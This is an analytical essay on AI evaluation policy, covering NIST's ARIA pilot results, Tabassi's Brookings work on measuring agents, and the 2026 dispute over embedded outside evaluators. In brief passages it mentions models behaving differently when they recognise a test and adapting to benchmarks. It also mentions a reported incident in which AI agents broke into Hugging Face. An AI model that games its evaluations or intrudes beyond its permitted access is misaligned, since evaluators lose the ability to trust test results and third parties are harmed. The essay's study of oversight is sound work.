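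Application C went the other way, falling from 6.3 in model testing to 2.8 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, that the model may struggle with single scripted prompts, or that the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The pilot doesn't show which explanation is right. If users overlooked dangerous recipes, the model-testing result is the one to believe, but if the script was unrealistic, the field result is probably closer to the truth.

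Greenberg and colleagues also found recurring problems, including unnatural dialogue, superfluous information and guardrail violations. The finding on superfluous information is doubtful. In field testing, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for it, and different chatbots with different tasks are unlikely to be that similar. The whole pilot had only 65 annotations of content quality, so the scores may reflect sparse data or the scoring method more than the chatbots.

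### The pilot's limits

Greenberg and colleagues used a small sample, with responses from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers and annotations of 196 sessions. They had far fewer sessions than the 508 dialogues in NIST's report, probably because they scored only three of the seven applications.

They also caution that the scores do not yet account for measurement uncertainty, a serious gap for a metrology agency. They therefore offer the trees as descriptions of individual applications, not as a way to rank them.

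CoRIx has not been formally validated either. Greenberg and colleagues list this as future work, so it is not yet known whether the index measures contextual robustness. In the pilot, the team decided after testing which questions would count toward validity and reliability. NIST now plans to decide this while designing the questions, and to explore giving some of them more weight than others. This is a small example of the loop Tabassi described, in which evaluators find a weakness in their method through testing and correct it in the next plan.

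The pilot scores are also narrower than the program's aim, covering only validity and reliability. NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), an overview written for the launch, describes that aim as helping organizations learn whether systems would be valid, reliable, safe, secure, private or fair in use.

Even with better data, measurement trees would often not produce a ranking. Under the formal definition, one tree scores no worse than another of the same design only if

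score of tree 1 at node *k* ≤ score of tree 2 at node *k*, for every node *k*

If one meal planner handles allergies better than another but gives more outdated information, neither ranks above the other. Greenberg and colleagues hope this will make it harder for developers to optimize for a single score.

Recruiting testers and paying people to read conversations also takes time and money, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that the upfront investment may be substantial. NIST scheduled the testing for the summer and fall of 2024, according to MeriTalk, and published its report in November 2025. Chatbots changed a great deal in that time. Tabassi's question about how to scale such tests is therefore still hard to answer, and the pilot covered only three narrow uses.

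### How close the pilot came to real use

Several of ARIA's designers developed the case further in 2025. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish an AI system's immediate outputs, which they call first-order effects, from the longer-term consequences of using it, which they call second-order effects. Schwartz was by then at Civitaas Insights, and the co-authors included staff of Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

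A benchmark can show how often a system gives an accurate answer, but not whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work. *Reality Check* recommends studying this by first asking the people affected what matters in their setting, then using red teaming and field testing to see what happens there. It is a position paper, so it relies on argument and earlier research. Schwartz and her new co-authors concede that every evaluation method has limitations and that people use AI in so many ways that comprehensive testing may be almost infinitely complex.

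By this standard, the pilot measured mostly first-order effects. Field testers answered their questionnaires right after the chat, so NIST could learn whether they liked a recipe but not whether anyone cooked it and had an allergic reaction. The questionnaire did ask how likely they were to make the meal, take the trip or watch the show, but this question, the closest to real behavior, is not one of the five used in the published field-test scores. All the field testers used a chatbot, so the pilot also could not compare them with people who planned the same meal from a cookbook.

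### The program in 2026

On September 18, 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, by Theodore Jensen, Przybocki and five colleagues. It sets out the components of an evaluation that follows the ARIA approach. The subtitle refers to "ARIA-style" evaluations, which suggests that NIST wants other organizations to run their own. That may be the most realistic way to get more uses of AI tested, since NIST could not test them all itself.

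The pilot, ARIA 0.1, is still the only round with published results. In June 2026, NIST's resource page for the program, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, listed materials from the pilot and a November 2024 workshop but no second round.

That summer NIST also launched a testbed program to evaluate AI models, which will begin with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). In August the agency released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026). TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation", and the draft is open for comments until October 6.

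## Tabassi at Brookings and the debate over AI measurement, 2025 to 2026

Tabassi left NIST, where her last post was chief AI advisor, before the agency published the results of the ARIA pilot. Brookings (2025) announced on January 30, 2025, that she would direct its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative, and she started on March 10.

### From improving AI to governing it

At NIST, Tabassi used to say that people cannot improve what they cannot measure. At Brookings the saying became "We cannot govern what we cannot measure", which opens *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a brief on a workshop Brookings held with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley.

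Like the earlier saying, this one is too strong if taken literally, because a government can ban a use of AI without any metric. Measurement matters most for rules about degree, such as a requirement that a system be accurate enough for its purpose. Tabassi qualified the claim at an event in April 2026, saying that people cannot, "or hardly can", manage what they cannot measure.

The larger change is in what she can recommend, since she no longer speaks for NIST. Brookings publications represent only their authors' views, and Tabassi has since published advice for governments and international bodies. She has not said how much risk is acceptable, and the workshop brief sets no threshold for it.

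Some of her NIST work continued without her. In January 2026 she interviewed Jesse Dunietz, who oversees much of NIST's work on AI standards, at an event recorded in Brookings' *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Dunietz described "zero drafts", an idea he credited largely to Tabassi. People had told NIST they wanted AI standards written quickly and with everyone involved, two goals that are hard to combine. NIST therefore writes a fairly mature text, takes comments from anybody, and hands the result to the American delegation to the international standards bodies. The delegation decides what to do with it.

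One of the first two drafts covers documentation for datasets and AI models. Dunietz hoped it would reach the international bodies by the end of 2026, though he couldn't be sure. Tabassi restated his estimate as "Fall 2026 plus minus one quarter".

### Company reports that are hard to compare

The January event also marked the release of *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Tabassi is one of its ten authors. HAIP stands for the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. Under its reporting framework, launched in February 2025, AI companies voluntarily answer 39 questions about how they manage risk, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the answers.

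Bogen and colleagues reviewed the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and conducted interviews. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. A customer comparing two suppliers could easily find that their reports covered different things.

Many of the questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which invites a yes followed by generalities. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most did not separate current practices from planned ones. To use an invented example, a reader learns very little from "we red-team our models before release", but could compare "testers made 2,000 attempts and 60 succeeded" with next year's figure, provided the testers try equally hard both times.

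The report recommends adding quantitative measures and being more open about audits, including who checked a company's claims, when, and what they found. Governments and large customers could consider good reporting when they choose suppliers. These proposals fit Tabassi's argument well, although she shares them with nine co-authors.

They also have a drawback, which Bogen and colleagues acknowledge. Small companies may drop out if the questions demand too much detail, and larger ones may resist comparisons that expose their weaknesses. The OECD launched a second version of the framework on May 28, 2026. Its design is meant to broaden participation, especially among small and medium-sized businesses (OECD, 2026). That is a reasonable aim, but it could make companies' answers harder to compare.

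### Why agents are harder to measure

Tabassi's most developed technical argument since leaving NIST is about AI agents, systems that plan and act through software tools with little supervision. She made it on April 15, 2026, in a panel recorded in Brookings' *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026).

Tabassi admitted to some nostalgia for testing static technology that gave the same output every time. Language models made testing harder, but an evaluator could still give a model one input, score one output, and run the test again. With an agent, the evaluator has to assess a sequence of decisions and actions. The agent also changes its surroundings as it works. If it books the last cheap seat on a flight, the price will be different in the next run.

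Errors accumulate too. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing *n* steps is 0.99^*n*, or 90 percent for ten steps and 37 percent for a hundred. This calculation is pessimistic because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes. When several agents pass work to each other, however, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and Tabassi said that finding the source may require the full history of their exchanges.

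She added that a chain of agents is only as secure as its weakest member, and that models can behave differently when they recognize a test. In her view, the problem goes beyond a shortage of good benchmarks, because metrology "was built for physical measurement" and AI increasingly challenges its assumptions that results can be reproduced and traced.

Her claim that reproducing results is almost impossible for agents seems too pessimistic. Evaluators can run an agent many times and check whether another laboratory gets a similar success rate, just as a second drug trial can confirm an average effect even though individual patients respond differently. This works if evaluators can reset the agent's surroundings, which is possible in a closed test environment but much harder on the live internet.

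Repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is, which a single accuracy score doesn't show. Suppose two agents each score 80 percent on ten tasks. Agent A always completes the same eight tasks and always fails the other two, while Agent B has an 80 percent chance of completing each task. If each agent attempts every task five times, A succeeds all five times on eight tasks, but B does so on only about three, because 0.8^5 is about 0.33. A business could safely give A the eight tasks it can do, but would have to check everything B produced. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues make this general point in their brief and call for standard tests of reliability.

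The brief suggests borrowing from psychology, political science and medicine, which have long experience in measuring abstract qualities. This is a shift from April 2024, when Tabassi compared the task with NIST's early work on length, mass and electricity. Psychologists who measure anxiety are probably a better model. They have no physical standard for anxiety, so they have to justify each questionnaire with evidence.

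The brief also recommends field tests, monitoring after release and detailed logs of what agents do. Brookings' *Agentic AI Evaluation*, the page for the workshop series, promises a research roadmap, shared benchmarks and open-source tools. These are still plans, and the brief mostly lists open questions.

### Governments adopt the language of measurement

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, about three months after Tabassi joined Brookings. In May 2026, CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as Carvao recounts in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. Carvao attributes the return to early testing to national security pressure and election-year politics, after the administration had spent much of the previous year taking apart President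 Biden's AI safety policies.

The international network of AI safety institutes now has "Measurement, Evaluation and Science" in its name. On February 26, 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a bill whose official title begins "To establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools". NIST has started an initiative on standards for AI agents and lists research on measuring them among its current efforts, according to NIST webinar slides (2026).

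None of this shows that Tabassi persuaded anyone. The vocabulary is as much NIST's as hers, and it has political appeal because a government that dislikes the phrase "AI safety" can still support better measurement.

Data for measuring responsible AI is also still scarce. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan notes that almost every leading developer publishes detailed results on what its models can do, while reporting on responsible AI remains patchy. The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey whose steering committee includes Tabassi, partly fills the gap by counting AI incidents, which rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The rise could mean that AI became more dangerous, but it could equally mean that more people used it or reported its failures.

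### Who writes the tests

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, ask what the word "standards" hides about AI evaluations. They are concerned that the companies that make and sell AI also play a leading part in designing and promoting the tests. A company can use the same evaluation to advertise its model, show that it governs itself responsibly, and argue that regulation is unnecessary.

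The word "standard" matters because people expect a standard to have gone through some public process of agreement, and a benchmark that a developer wrote for its own launch has not.

Of the main criticisms, this one applies most directly to Tabassi's position. She has long supported the American arrangement in which industry leads the writing of standards, and companies write their own HAIP reports. The zero drafts partly address the criticism, since NIST writes the first version and takes input from universities, small companies and nonprofit groups. But inviting comments from everyone doesn't give a small nonprofit the staff that a large developer has to write detailed ones.

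Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) offer a stronger answer. They agree that current evaluation is thin, but argue that existing American law on government performance, evidence-based policy and procurement already authorizes continuing, more rigorous evaluation. On this view, an agency buying an AI system can require its own tests rather than accept the seller's, and can keep checking the system after the purchase. That would help more with systems the government buys than with chatbots sold to the public.

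### Performing for the test

Gasser and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight of AI has fallen into a "measurement trap". When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. They compare AI benchmarks with school examinations that lead teachers to teach to the test. A model can score higher each year without becoming safer or more useful, and the evaluation can end up measuring little except the ability to pass it.

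In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser and colleagues propose governing by inquiry. Regulators would study how models adapt to evaluation and how they perform after release, and would revise the oversight system as they learned. Gasser and colleagues give the European Union's AI Act some credit for requiring monitoring and reports of serious incidents for high-risk systems once they are on the market. But they ask what institutions should do when the monitoring becomes predictable.

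Much of this criticism applies to a less cautious trust in benchmarks than Tabassi's. Her workshop brief quotes the same maxim about measures and targets, Goodhart's law, and recommends testing agents in unfamiliar environments. Her earlier plans at NIST also included revising the measurements with experience.

The question about predictable monitoring applies to Tabassi's position, because a company can prepare for a field test too. A company that knows volunteers will ask for meal plans can polish the meal plans. Her approach starts with agreeing on a definition, and people who have spent two years negotiating one may be slow to admit that developers have learned to satisfy it without improving anything.

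Keeping the questions secret, as NIST did with its fingerprint images, helps with part of this, but it cannot fix a test that has the wrong questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models.

Manheim gives the best general reply in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*. He accepts that all evaluations are wrong in some way but says that some are still useful. People go wrong both by trusting the results blindly and by ignoring them, as some skeptics did when they kept insisting that AI could not do things it was already doing. A regulator who governs by inquiry will still need measurements.

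### Whether a test supports the claim

Another criticism is that evaluation is not yet a science, because many tests lack validity. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, reduces the problem to asking what someone claims about the system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

Suppose a company says its agent can run a hospital's appointment desk, and supports this with a score of 95 percent on 500 written questions about scheduling rules. The questions may be a sound test of the agent's knowledge of the rules, but they leave out much of the job, such as dealing with a confused caller. This is a problem of content validity. Nobody has checked whether agents with higher scores make fewer mistakes at a real desk, which is a problem of predictive validity. The score could support a narrower claim about the agent's knowledge of the rules, and the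 company should make that claim instead.

Tabassi agrees with almost all of this criticism. The workshop brief recommends these same kinds of validity as a basis for testing agents. At the April event, Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California said that engineers who work on aviation and medical devices have a set of methods for understanding complex systems, and that "We have nothing like that in ai". Tabassi agreed and added that other industries had learned from serious accidents, and that she would like AI to avoid such accidents.

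Still, the criticism is a problem for anyone who wants measurement to come before rules. Showing predictive validity takes time because researchers have to observe how systems perform in use, and developers may replace a model before the study ends. Governments will have to make some decisions with unvalidated tests. Officials can at least follow the Stanford guide's advice and refuse to draw a broad conclusion from a narrow test.

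### The dispute over outside evaluators

In the fall of 2026 the debate shifted from the quality of tests to the people who run them. Outside evaluators had long complained about their working conditions, and in January 2026 *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reported that they often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time. A European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

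Anthropic then pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and on September 12 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this might matter. Evaluators used to receive the finished model shortly before release, when the company may already have been using it internally for months. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can inspect by questioning a model. Apollo argues that late tests could not have caught problems like those behind the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been working to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the reasoning is sound.

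Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* makes a similar case with an example from metrology. A chipmaker that measures a silicon wafer after each production step can learn which step went wrong while there is still time to act, whereas testing only at the end of the line shows just that the wafer failed. The article proposes that CAISI publish some of its evaluations of leading models alongside its classified work.

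Access solves only part of the problem, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. The article is about how to ensure that access produces useful results. An evaluator based inside an AI company can still choose an invalid test or be unable to publish an important finding.

On September 18, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to control what they publish and to disclose their methods and the access they received. They say AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organizations, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. They also want each company to admit several organizations and let them say where they disagree.

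Doubts continued through the fall. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR on questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

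The sharpest criticism came from Bak-Coleman (2026), whose *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* examined the forum's separate rules on conflicts of interest. According to Bak-Coleman, the rules overlook recent employment at, past consulting for and pending job offers from the company under evaluation, and they allow an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Even an evaluator with none of these ties may soften a report in the hope of being invited back. These gaps could let bias in, but they don't show that any particular evaluation was biased. Admitting several evaluators, as the letter proposes, would reduce the reliance on any one of them, but all of them would still want to be invited back.

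Tabassi's case for measurement so far barely addresses the independence of evaluators. The workshop brief calls for credible, independent assessments in one short paragraph and warns elsewhere that grants alone probably cannot sustain outside evaluators. It does not say who should pay or choose them. These questions hardly arose at NIST, because the agency ran the fingerprint tests itself and its budget did not depend on whether a vendor liked the results.

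Metrologists compare laboratories by having each one measure the same sample, which would help here too. Two evaluators with different funders could test the same version of a model without seeing each other's findings, then publish both sets of results. If the results disagreed, outsiders would at least know that something needed explaining.
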